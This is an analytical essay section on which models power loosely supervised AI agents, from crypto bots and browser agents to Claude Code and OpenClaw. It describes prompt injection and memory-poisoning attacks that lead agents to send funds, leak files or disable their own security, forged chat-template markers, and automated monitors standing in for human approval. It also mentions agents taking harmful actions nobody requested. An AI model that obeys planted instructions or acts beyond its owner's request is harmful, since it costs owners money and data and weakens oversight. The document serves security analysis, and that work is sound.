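The evidence on aixbt shows that a machine wrote its replies, but not which model. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, pointed out that aixbt published its reply logs in real time and answered around the clock in a consistent voice. When the site's reviewer asked about football, aixbt described a title race between Manchester City and Liverpool that was a year out of date, as a language model with an old training cut-off would. Open-weight and closed models both have cut-offs, so the answer doesn't show which kind aixbt used.

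Luna, an agent unrelated to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Luna, ran on Virtuals, a platform for launching agents together with coins that people could buy. Blockworks, a crypto research firm, explains that Virtuals tied its own coin to the cost of launching agents and running their models. The platform's design therefore already accounted for Luna's running costs, and investors did not need to know which model it used. Gao and colleagues list Virtuals as closed source, so outsiders could not simply read its code. They list ZerePy, the framework from Zerebro's developers, as open source, but do not name the models it uses.

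Unlike the other agents in this section, Freysa had public code. On 22 November 2024 its developers released what they called the first adversarial agent game. Players paid in the cryptocurrency ether to send the agent a message, and the agent had a tool that could transfer the whole prize fund to the sender. Each message cost more than the last. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* (2024) reports that the price reached $444.36 by the end, after 195 people had sent 482 messages, and calls the game a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. The winner took about $47,000 by persuading the agent to misread what its transfer function was for, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

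Of these agents, Freysa best fits the definition of an incautious deployment, because it controlled real money and could pay it out without human approval. It was also a deliberate stunt with a capped loss, and the developers expected someone to win. The 481 failed messages are weak evidence that the model was robust, since many players were presumably trying the same few ideas, and the message that worked drained all the money at once.

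### Attacks on agents with wallets

Ordinary elizaOS agents had the same problem but drew less publicity. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave an elizaOS agent an X account and a crypto wallet, and had it post and reply as such agents usually do. A stranger's message on X was enough to make it send funds to the attacker. The attack worked first on a test network, where the money is worthless, and then on the main Ethereum network, where the agent sent a small amount of real ether. The harness kept the wallet's private keys from the model, but this did not prevent the attack because the model could still call the payment tool.

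A warning in the prompt to treat outside text as data stopped this simple attack, but not one that worked through the agent's memory. elizaOS saved conversations from every user and platform in one shared memory and fed parts of it back to the model. Patlan and colleagues planted false records there through one platform, and the agent later misdirected payments that people requested on another.

To test how much the choice of model mattered, they built a benchmark of more than 150 crypto tasks and over 500 attacks, and ran its multi-step tasks on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models that completed more tasks when not under attack also resisted attacks better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the four, was almost immune to instructions hidden in outside data. But attacks that corrupted the agent's memory still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most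 advanced model.

All four of those models were closed. The study's one open-weight model, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ran only on simpler single-step tasks, so its scores can't be compared with the others'.

| Qwen2.5-14B on 121 memory attacks | Attack succeeded | User's task still done correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 85.1% | 44.6% |
| After security fine-tuning | 1.7% | 85.1% |

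Successful attacks fell from 103 to 2 after Patlan and colleagues trained the model on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 harmless ones. The model became no worse at ordinary tasks. The training examples closely resembled the test, so the result probably overstates the protection against a real attacker, who would vary the method. Still, the same property that let Ayrey train restraint out of a Llama model would let a careful owner train it in, though few hobbyists are likely to have done this.

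Owners can also defend an agent without changing the model, by limiting payments to approved addresses or having the harness ask for confirmation by phone or email. Patlan and colleagues regard confirmation as a last resort, because it defeats the purpose of automating the job. Automation is roughly why an owner gives an agent a wallet, which explains why these agents ran without approvals even though the tools for adding them were simple.

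### Personality counted for more than capability

Truth Terminal's success had little to do with competence. Ayrey told Agnew that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". According to Dodge, it gained 8,000 followers in its first week because it was strange and funny on a site full of repetitive posts. The people who sent it coins wanted its attention. A model that reasoned better would not have brought them more of it, and a more polite model might have brought them less.

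Posting was also easier than the work AutoGPT attempted. A post is a single step, so errors don't compound as they did over AutoGPT's long runs. When a person chooses among several drafts, as Ayrey did, even a model that was right half the time would look capable. Mistakes are also hard to define for a joke account.

elizaOS shows the same indifference to capability on the developers' side. Gao and colleagues ran it on GAIA, a set of practical questions for general assistants, and it averaged 19.42%. GPT-4o scored 29% in the same comparison, and Langfun, a competing system, 49.33%. To show that elizaOS led its crypto rivals, they asked more than 50 AI researchers and blockchain developers to rate the frameworks, and the criteria they highlight are the range of model providers, blockchains, functions and social networks on offer. None of those is a measure of whether the agent gets things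 right. Projects adopted it in large numbers anyway.

An open-weight model had one advantage for a character like this. Ayrey could permanently remove the assistant's manners, and no provider could then withdraw or change the model. At the outset, price and the freedom to run without limits had seemed likelier reasons to choose open weights. This case gives some support to the premise that hobbyists with unusual plans end up on downloadable models.

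The advantage has limits. Ayrey got the Goatse religion itself out of Claude, a closed model, through persistent prompting alone. In 2025, a developer who wanted a rude trading mascot could write the rudeness into a character file and let elizaOS send it to Claude, which elizaOS by then tried first if the developer had an Anthropic key. Refusals matter when a persona depends on saying what closed models won't say, but most of the crypto agents were selling market commentary. Once an agent also holds money, Patlan and colleagues' results give its owner a practical reason to pay for the stronger model.

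The crypto agents only partly support the claim under test. Only one bold agent is reasonably well documented as running on an open-weight model, and a human chose its posts and it may not have had access to its own wallet. The agents that controlled money without approval ran on unknown models, or on whichever model matched the API key the owner had put in a settings file. The claim also assumes that a weaker model can do less, but the GOAT token reached a market value of a billion dollars through a weak model's posts. This was possible because the model only had to interest traders, who took all the actions themselves.

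The personality that attracted the traders also made the agent easy to pressure. Dodge reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a coin because an account had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. If Ayrey was approving posts at the time, he approved that one. He later built a filter that reduced the agent's interactions with crypto accounts.

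## Computer-use and coding assistants with approvals switched off, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders cannot tell which models most of the crypto agents ran on. Tools that let an agent control a whole browser or computer are easier to trace because their developers published a default or recommended model, which in 2025 was nearly always closed. It is much harder to find out how many users let these tools act without asking. The best figures come from Anthropic, which publishes data on its own coding agent, Claude Code.

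### The models developers recommended in 2025

Of these tools, Open Interpreter is the most similar to AutoGPT. The user types a request in a terminal, the model writes Python code, and the program runs it directly on the user's computer once the user agrees. The documentation lists GPT-4 Turbo as the default model and describes the program as designed for GPT-4. Willison (2024, *open-interpreter*) tried it in November 2024 and found that it asked for an OpenAI key to use GPT-4o. Users could switch to a local model with a single flag.

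Browser Use lets a model click, type and fill in forms on websites. In 2025 its developers recommended GPT-4o, which scored 89% on WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks, though they had not yet tested every model. They listed instructions for DeepSeek, Qwen and local models as coming soon. In a later version of the documentation, they recommended GPT-4.1, at about one cent per step, but reported that the most popular model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small-tier Google model that cost a tenth as much.

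That detail matters because Browser Use had no approval step to switch off. The *Browser Use* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products run by academic researchers, records no approval requirements or safety guardrails. It puts the tool at the observer level, the highest on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user can pause or stop the agent but otherwise only assigns the task. Many of the least supervised browser agents of 2025 therefore probably did run on a weak model, as the claim under test predicts, but the model was closed.

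Members of the team behind MetaGPT, another agent project, built OpenManus as a free alternative to Manus, a commercial agent that required an invitation code. They say they launched the prototype within three hours. They told users to copy a sample settings file that names GPT-4o and OpenAI's address, so anyone who only pasted in a key ran GPT-4o.

The coding agent OpenHands recommended Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on their results on SWE-bench, a test in which a model fixes real bugs from GitHub projects. It also resold models at cost, offering Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini and two Devstral models from the French company Mistral, the smaller of which is open-weight. Cline, a coding agent for the VS Code editor, began in 2024 as Claude Dev, so its developer evidently had Claude in mind. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models.

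By 2026 these documents featured open-weight models more prominently. Real Python's *Open Interpreter* describes the current version as a modified copy of Codex, tuned to get good results from cheap and open-weight models. OpenHands now lists strong open-weight models beside closed ones. It advises users to pick "the strongest model you can afford" for long or high-stakes tasks and cheaper models for routine edits. Users who follow that advice give their most ambitious tasks to their strongest model, which is the reverse of the pattern under test.

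Browser Use also supports open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash through a hosting company. Its developers warn that smaller Qwen models may return malformed actions, as Vicuna did in AutoGPT. The documentation now lists the developers' own model first, while Browser Use's *Models*, which covers the paid cloud service, recommends Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Price probably explains much of how users respond to such advice. On a set of 100 hard browser tasks, Browser Use found that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 and GPT-5.5, the next-best frontier model, completed 68. The Fable run cost $580.87, or nearly $6 per task, which few hobbyists would pay for a simple job such as filling in a form.

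### Approval prompts and the settings that remove them

Most of these tools have an equivalent of AutoGPT's `--continuous` flag, which removed the approval prompts. Open Interpreter had an "Auto Run" setting that ran code without confirmation. The 2026 version has a `--yolo` flag, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Real Python considers the flag suitable only for throwaway environments.

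Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could gradually loosen this. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt stopped similar ones. An allow-rule in a settings file approved a whole class of commands in advance. Starting a session in `bypassPermissions` mode removed the prompts altogether.

Allow-rules can permit much more than they seem to. The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets Claude run any Python program without asking. Since a Python program can delete or upload files, a user who writes that rule to save a few clicks has approved nearly everything.

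### How often Claude Code users remove them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, tracks people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, though it grants that some users may be changing a default that never suited them. Selection also affects the curve. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months before publication took about five a day, so the right-hand end describes the heaviest users, and people who had a bad experience may have left before then. The curve therefore doesn't show that an average user's habits would change as much.

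The same users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they were replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring, which is plausible for someone at the screen but isn't reassuring about an agent left running overnight.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' willingness to delegate mattered as well as the model's ability. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. One of Anthropic's guesses is that people went back to narrower work tasks after a holiday spent on hobby projects. This guess is one of the few hints in the data that hobbyists delegate more than people at work.

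Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, has blunter numbers:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.
- 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June.
- Users refused 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude put up for approval.

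The 62% figure includes anyone who ever did either, even though clicking "don't ask again" once is far milder than bypassing all approvals. The 25% figure is the better measure of unsupervised work, although it counts sessions and so gives heavy users more weight.

Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules, such as the Python one, that in effect do the same. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those with allow-rules. If they cover only those with allow-rules, the two groups together make up about 24% of all command-line users.

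The 97% of requests that users approve probably include many they didn't read closely, so even the sessions that kept the prompts were less supervised than they look. The 3% refusal rate could simply reflect that most requests are harmless, but users push back more often on plans, which suggests that they do object when they read what they are approving.

### Who delegates more

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well each person understood the task in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. A prompt from an expert led to about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

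Experts' sessions also ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' did. Long chains of actions taken without approval were therefore more common among experts. This fits the idea that people give more freedom to an agent that rarely fails them, but a model judged expertise by reading transcripts, which is a rough measure.

This study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a script or scheduled job starts Claude without a person present. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. The least supervised agents would probably be found there.

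Anthropic's February study gets a little closer to them with a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own software made over the API. A model scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Types of work that scored high for autonomy included trading cryptocurrency for profit (7.7), watching an inbox for urgent messages (7.5) and routine "heartbeat" checks on a system's health (8.0). Claude did this work, which looks much like the jobs that personal agents do.

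A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none but rarely missed one. About a quarter of the calls, or more, had nobody visibly involved. Some of these were probably tests or simulated trades, and customers may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

These figures cover only Claude, so they show that a large amount of unsupervised work ran on closed models from a leading developer, but not what share of all unsupervised work did. Anthropic's figures on bypassed permissions don't separate hobbyists from professionals, and professionals were clearly doing it too. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

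### What auto mode changed

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

In auto mode, an automated classifier replaces the person and checks each action before it happens, looking for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules as broad as the Python one. A separate check scans incoming web pages and files for prompt injection.

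Anthropic compared auto mode with human review in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

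The testers were not protecting their own files, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Neither effect is likely to close such a large gap, but 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often a worried owner would notice.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

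Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection. It ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each against both tools. The attacks aimed to leak data, steal credentials or commit fraud.

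| Model and setting | What checks each action | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | a classifier | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, permissions bypassed | nothing | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | an automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | nothing | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test also left out the protections built into each company's browser extension. Still, the attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made the attacks more effective against newer Claude models.

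Claude with no checks resisted better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with a reviewer, so the risk of switching off approvals depends heavily on the underlying model. Trajectory Labs' published comparison doesn't include an open-weight model, which would be the most useful addition.

Auto mode makes the term "incautious deployment" hard to apply. An auto-mode session with real permissions fits the definition, but on Anthropic's evidence it is safer than ordinary human approval. After August it was also the standard setting for individual subscribers, so letting an agent act without a person's sign-off no longer marked a user as reckless. Users who stay in bypass mode do stand out. Anthropic left their chosen defaults in place and asked them at most once whether they wanted to switch.

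### Thirty products, mostly on three model families

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Twelve were chat applications with tools (including Claude Code), five were browser agents and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. Nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Apart from the developers of those models, only Chinese developers ran models of their own.

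Browser agents had the least supervision while working, with the user acting as an approver or observer. Command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Once deployed, many business platforms also ran with high autonomy, triggered by a new email or a database change with no human involved in the task. This weakens the premise that hobbyists delegate most boldly, although a business platform usually has narrower permissions than a personal agent with a shell.

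The index is weak evidence about hobbyists because its inclusion rules exclude most of them. A product had to attract at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or come from either a company worth at least $1 billion or a developer prominent enough to have joined certain industry groups or safety agreements. It also had to work off the shelf for someone with no software engineering skill, which ruled out development frameworks, and handle general tasks, which ruled out tools that only write code. An agent that someone built by connecting a downloaded model to a home-made script would not qualify. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller agents may behave differently.

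They also recorded that nine of the 30 products let users choose among providers. They described Browser Use only as supporting a range of frontier models, so a reader would not learn from its entry that its users had preferred Gemini Flash. Their cutoff date was just before OpenClaw became popular.

### Open-weight models on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The share of tokens from open-weight models grew through the year to about a third by late 2025. Much of the growth came from Chinese models, whose share rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens to nearly 30% in some weeks.

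The one-third share is weaker support for the premise that hobbyists run open-weight models than it first seems, because about 52% of the open-weight tokens went to role-play, such as interactive fiction and character chat. A role-play model writes text for a person to read and normally has no access to files or accounts that it could damage. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are popular for role-play because they have fewer content filters. Ayrey built Truth Terminal on Llama for a similar reason.

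Coding grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens, but only 15 to 20% of their use was coding. That is 5 to 7% of all tokens, or very roughly a tenth of the coding. Claude alone accounted for more than 60% of spending on coding for most of the period.

Tool use is the closest proxy in the data for agents taking actions. Aubakirova and colleagues give no open-weight percentage for it, but the leading models were closed. In early 2025, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models accounted for most of the tokens in requests that called a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained quickly from late September, while GLM 4.5, an open-weight Chinese model, gained a noticeable share. GPT-4o mini was a small-tier model, so a good part of the early tool use ran on a weak, closed model, as it did at Browser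 Use.

The labels are rough. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data, and used at most the first 1,000 characters of each. In an agent's prompt, those characters are often the harness's standing instructions, so the label may describe the harness better than the task. Aubakirova and colleagues also could not see whether anyone was supervising the agents.

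They describe hobbyists as very sensitive to cost and drawn to cheap models. That may well be true, but their data does not identify hobbyists. Across all the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

OpenRouter's counts also leave out subscriptions and home hardware, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that small open-weight models are the ones users most often host themselves. The total use of small models may therefore have grown in 2025 even though their share on OpenRouter fell. OpenRouter has since begun to rank models by their OpenClaw traffic, which better reflects personal agents but has the same two gaps.

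## OpenClaw's launch on Claude Opus, winter 2025 to 2026

Token and session counts rarely separate personal agents from other uses. OpenClaw is easier to study because its developers published their advice on which models to use, along with later revisions. When many hobbyists began using OpenClaw in January 2026, its developers recommended running it on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model.

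Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. It was a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages, and he named the assistant Clawd, a pun on Claude. The software was first called Warelay, then Clawdis from 3 December and Clawdbot from 2 January. After Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun, Steinberger and his users chose the name Moltbot in a Discord chat, and the change took effect on 27 January. He wrote in OpenClaw's launch post that he never found Moltbot easy to say, and he changed the name to OpenClaw on 30 January. Project documents that use the name Clawdbot almost certainly date from January 2026.

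By the last renaming the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a week. *Agents Unleashed* traces the surge to a post on Hacker News in late January and reports that OpenClaw attracted more Google searches than Claude Code. On 2 March it had 247,000 stars. AutoGPT had reached 44,000 in its first week, which seemed extraordinary at the time. Star counts don't show how many people installed the software. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after OpenClaw.

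Imitators appeared quickly. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 similar projects, including one for a microcontroller, which is too small to hold a capable language model and so has to call one running elsewhere.

### A program that is always on

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw forensically in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed a February version on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk taken before and after each action.

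Users talk to the gateway through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal or iMessage. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. The gateway adds the chat history, the available skills and a list of permitted tools to the message, then runs the same loop as AutoGPT and Codex. When the task succeeds or fails, the gateway sends the answer to the same chat.

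The tools include a shell, file access, a web browser and the messaging accounts. Memory is mostly plain text files in which the agent notes facts about its owner and its work. A small database lets the agent find old notes by meaning as well as by exact words.

A skill is a folder that contains a file of instructions for a task and sometimes code. Users can write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, a public registry. If ClawHub is switched on, the agent can search for skills and install them itself.

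OpenClaw can start work without a message from its owner. Scheduled jobs run at set times, and a "heartbeat" wakes the agent periodically to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw has no end point, unlike AutoGPT, which in principle stopped once it reached its goal. *The era of the single default model is over* (gchlebus, 2026) argues that a good model for this kind of background work has to use tools reliably and recover from partial failures over long sessions, which a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee.

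### Full access by default

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the project's guide as of 12 January, calls an agent with shell access "spicy" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. According to the guide, the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone if the user has connected WhatsApp.

In a normal installation, the owner's conversations with the agent ran directly on the owner's machine. OpenClaw's README from early 2026 states that the agent "has full access when it's just you". Sandboxing was optional, and users could limit it to group chats. According to OpenClaw's security notes, commands on the host machine needed no approval unless the owner had configured approvals.

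A default OpenClaw installation was therefore an incautious deployment as soon as its owner connected it to a real account. The owner might read every reply but would usually see a command only after it had run. AutoGPT's users had to add a flag, which came with a warning, to run their agents this way.

The default protections mostly dealt with strangers. If someone unknown messaged the agent, it ignored the text and replied with a pairing code that expired after an hour. The owner had to approve the code before the two could talk. This would have stopped many attacks, but it did nothing about people the owner had already let in. On the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in the home folder and share the output, and it posted the whole directory structure to a group chat. Another tester told the agent that Steinberger might be lying to it and suggested it look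 for clues on the hard drive.

Pairing also did not help with text that the agent fetched itself. Security researchers objected mainly to this combination of outside text and broad power. Li and colleagues argue that four properties are manageable separately but dangerous together: the agent reads untrusted content, continues tasks by itself, accepts extensions, and often has access to files, credentials and the system. Their paper is an argument about design and includes no experiments. They also point out that an agent can cause harm without an attacker, for example by misreading a vague request and deleting the wrong files.

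Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February. The agent usually ran with its owner's privileges and could access its own program files and settings, so an instruction hidden in a web page could, in theory, make it switch off its own security features. If the owner had allowed administrator commands without a password, the attacker could then change user passwords and keep control of the machine.

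Eykholt and colleagues distinguish OpenClaw's power to act as the user from ordinary bugs. OpenClaw had bugs too, including one that let an attacker run code on the machine after a single click, but developers can patch those. They can't remove the power to act as the user without defeating the software's purpose, because that power is why people install it. Eykholt and colleagues credit the developers with adding many layers of defence. But the rules applied to the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, their order of precedence was complicated, and users could easily get them wrong.

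Jin and colleagues add that an instruction planted in one chat may influence a different chat weeks later, because OpenClaw keeps transcripts and notes. Patlan and colleagues had already exploited the same weakness in elizaOS, the crypto harness. Skills opened another route for attack, and Cisco's security team found a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge.

### Why the developers chose Opus

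Quality was one reason for using Opus. In a change to Clawdbot's docs made by 12 January, the developers called Opus 4.5 the most useful general model for coding and GPT 5.2 Codex another strong option. For personal assistant work, they wrote that "nothing comes close to Opus". They suggested the $200 Max subscription for anyone committing fully to Claude, though Anthropic and the makers of outside harnesses soon came into conflict over such plans.

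In the same change, the developers also gave a safety reason for recommending Opus 4.5: it was "quite good at recognizing prompt injections", and weaker models, they added, increase risk. In Clawdbot's README, Steinberger "strongly" recommended a paid Claude plan with Opus 4.5, citing the model's handling of long contexts and its resistance to injection.

Another January change to Clawdbot's docs listed Opus 4.5 as the "recommended default", Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good alternative, and GPT-5.2 as the budget choice, described as "very reliable, less personality". If a user typed a model's name without its provider, the software defaulted to Anthropic. Unlike AutoGPT in 2023, OpenClaw accepted any company's models, so its recommendation is weaker evidence of what people ran.

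At first, the developers' evidence for the safety reason was an announcement from Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic gives more detailed figures in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Its automated attacker combined many known injection techniques and made between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts per condition against Claude for Chrome, the company's browser extension. By September 2026 the developers could also cite a public contest in which attackers made 272,000 attempts across 41 agent scenarios. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* gives the results.

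| Model | Chrome attacks that worked, no safeguards | Chrome attacks that worked, improved safeguards | Contest attacks that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not in the test | not in the test | 8.5% |

The rates from the two tests are not directly comparable because the contest used a stricter standard, counting an attack only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Opus did best in each test, so the results support the developers' advice.

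Small differences in these rates matter for an agent that reads mail all day. If each hostile message succeeds independently at the contest rate, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 5% for Opus 4.5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a hundred messages, the chance for Opus rises to 39%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures could be higher. OpenClaw's developers cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt, and Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in the same article that praised Opus 4.5.

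In Chrome, adding the improved safeguards cut successful attacks by at least four fifths for every Claude model in the table, compared with about two fifths for moving from Sonnet to Opus. Those safeguards were part of Anthropic's extension, so an OpenClaw user who connected the same model probably didn't get most of them.

Across companies, more capable models are not always more resistant to attacks. Haiku 4.5 is a small-tier model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's flagship for much of 2025, yet far fewer attacks succeeded against Haiku in the contest. Trajectory Labs also found large differences between two companies' strong models when it tested Claude Code and Codex. So when the developers changed their advice from "use Opus" to "use a strong model", their safety advice became less precise.

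### The wording from January to October

| When | Where the developers gave the advice | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | README and FAQ | Opus 4.5, preferably on a paid Claude plan |
| Early 2026, after Opus 4.6 came out | README | Opus 4.6, on the same plans |
| April 2026 | Guide to choosing models | the strongest latest-generation model available, avoiding weaker ones for agents with tools |
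| September 2026 | Guide to prompt injection | the best tier of the latest generation for any agent with tools |
| October 2026 | FAQ | the strongest latest-generation model that the user's provider offers |

The README that recommended Opus 4.6 listed OpenAI as a sponsor. The developers were recommending a sponsor's competitor, which makes it more likely that they meant it. In a later version of OpenClaw's README, the recommendation no longer names a model or its developer. Steinberger's move to OpenAI may have contributed to the change, but the project was also supporting more and more providers, and any model it named was out of date within weeks.

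Sometime between January and September, the developers changed their advice about older and smaller models from "avoid" to "do not use" for agents that have tools or read untrusted mail. In January they told users to decide first who could talk to the agent, then where it could act, and last which model to use, on the assumption that someone would manipulate the model. By September they were calling model choice the "first and cheapest layer" of defence, with approvals and sandboxing behind it for anything the user couldn't risk losing.

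Self-hosted models have an additional weakness. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the system's, and some self-hosted servers treat these markers as genuine even when they appear inside a web page or email. An attacker can then forge a message that seems to come from the system. OpenClaw strips the markers from outside text, and OpenAI and Anthropic filter them on their own services.

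The advice also had exceptions. OpenClaw's *FAQ*, from October, suggests cheaper models for routine, low-stakes chat and explains how to make a model from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, the default and switch to OpenAI's for complex tasks. In September, the sample settings in OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent models* still had Opus 4.6 as the main model, with MiniMax M2.7 as the fallback if Opus failed.

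### Who follows the advice

Together, the safety documents tie an agent's permissions to the strength of its model. They recommend the best model for an agent with full access. For a small model, they recommend read-only tools, a sandbox, and no web access unless the inputs are tightly controlled. If everyone followed this advice, the OpenClaw users who grant the most access would be running frontier models and the weak models would be restricted, which is the opposite of the claim under test.

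A person who reads the security guide closely enough to choose a model for its resistance to prompt injection probably also turns on the sandbox. A careless owner might skip both steps and connect whatever model was free. The strongest models would then end up with the more careful users, even though the developers had encouraged everyone to use them.

People could see the model recommendation without reading the security guide, though, because Steinberger put it in the README, above the installation command. He promised a better assistant as well as a safer one. A user who cared nothing about security still had good reasons to choose Opus, including the personality that the developers found lacking in GPT-5.2. So the advice probably reached careless users too, at least those who could afford Opus. The number of such users would have to come from the usage counts.

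Whether the advice made people safer depends on the danger. A model that is better at resisting planted instructions gives its owner more protection from thieves, but it does less to keep an agent from misunderstanding its owner. People worried about losing control of AI could also object that the advice put the most capable models on machines where nobody approved the commands.

### Moltbook

On 28 January, the day after the name change to Moltbot, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum that people may read but where only AI agents may post, comment and vote. Owners register their agents by posting a "claim" on X. A cryptocurrency called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800% within a day, helped by Marc Andreessen following Moltbook's account. Andreessen had earlier sent Bitcoin to Truth Terminal. Meta now owns the site.

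The models behind the agents mostly have to be inferred, because a claim on X identifies only an agent's owner. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, whose developers were recommending Opus 4.5 that week, so a good share of the early posts probably came from Claude. But the OpenClaw release of 30 January added support for two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and owners could switch models at any time. Writing style is a poor guide to the model because the owner's persona file also shapes it.

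It is equally hard to tell from the number of registered accounts how many agents were posting on their own. At launch Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and a Wired reporter got in and posted as one. 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. In February Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to let agents through and keep people out. It may stop people from typing posts by hand, but it doesn't stop them from telling an agent what to write.

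*Agents Unleashed* quotes one post from an agents' forum: "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" The post would read the same whether a person typed it as a joke, an owner asked an agent for something provocative, or an agent wrote it after a heartbeat woke it with no instruction except to take part.

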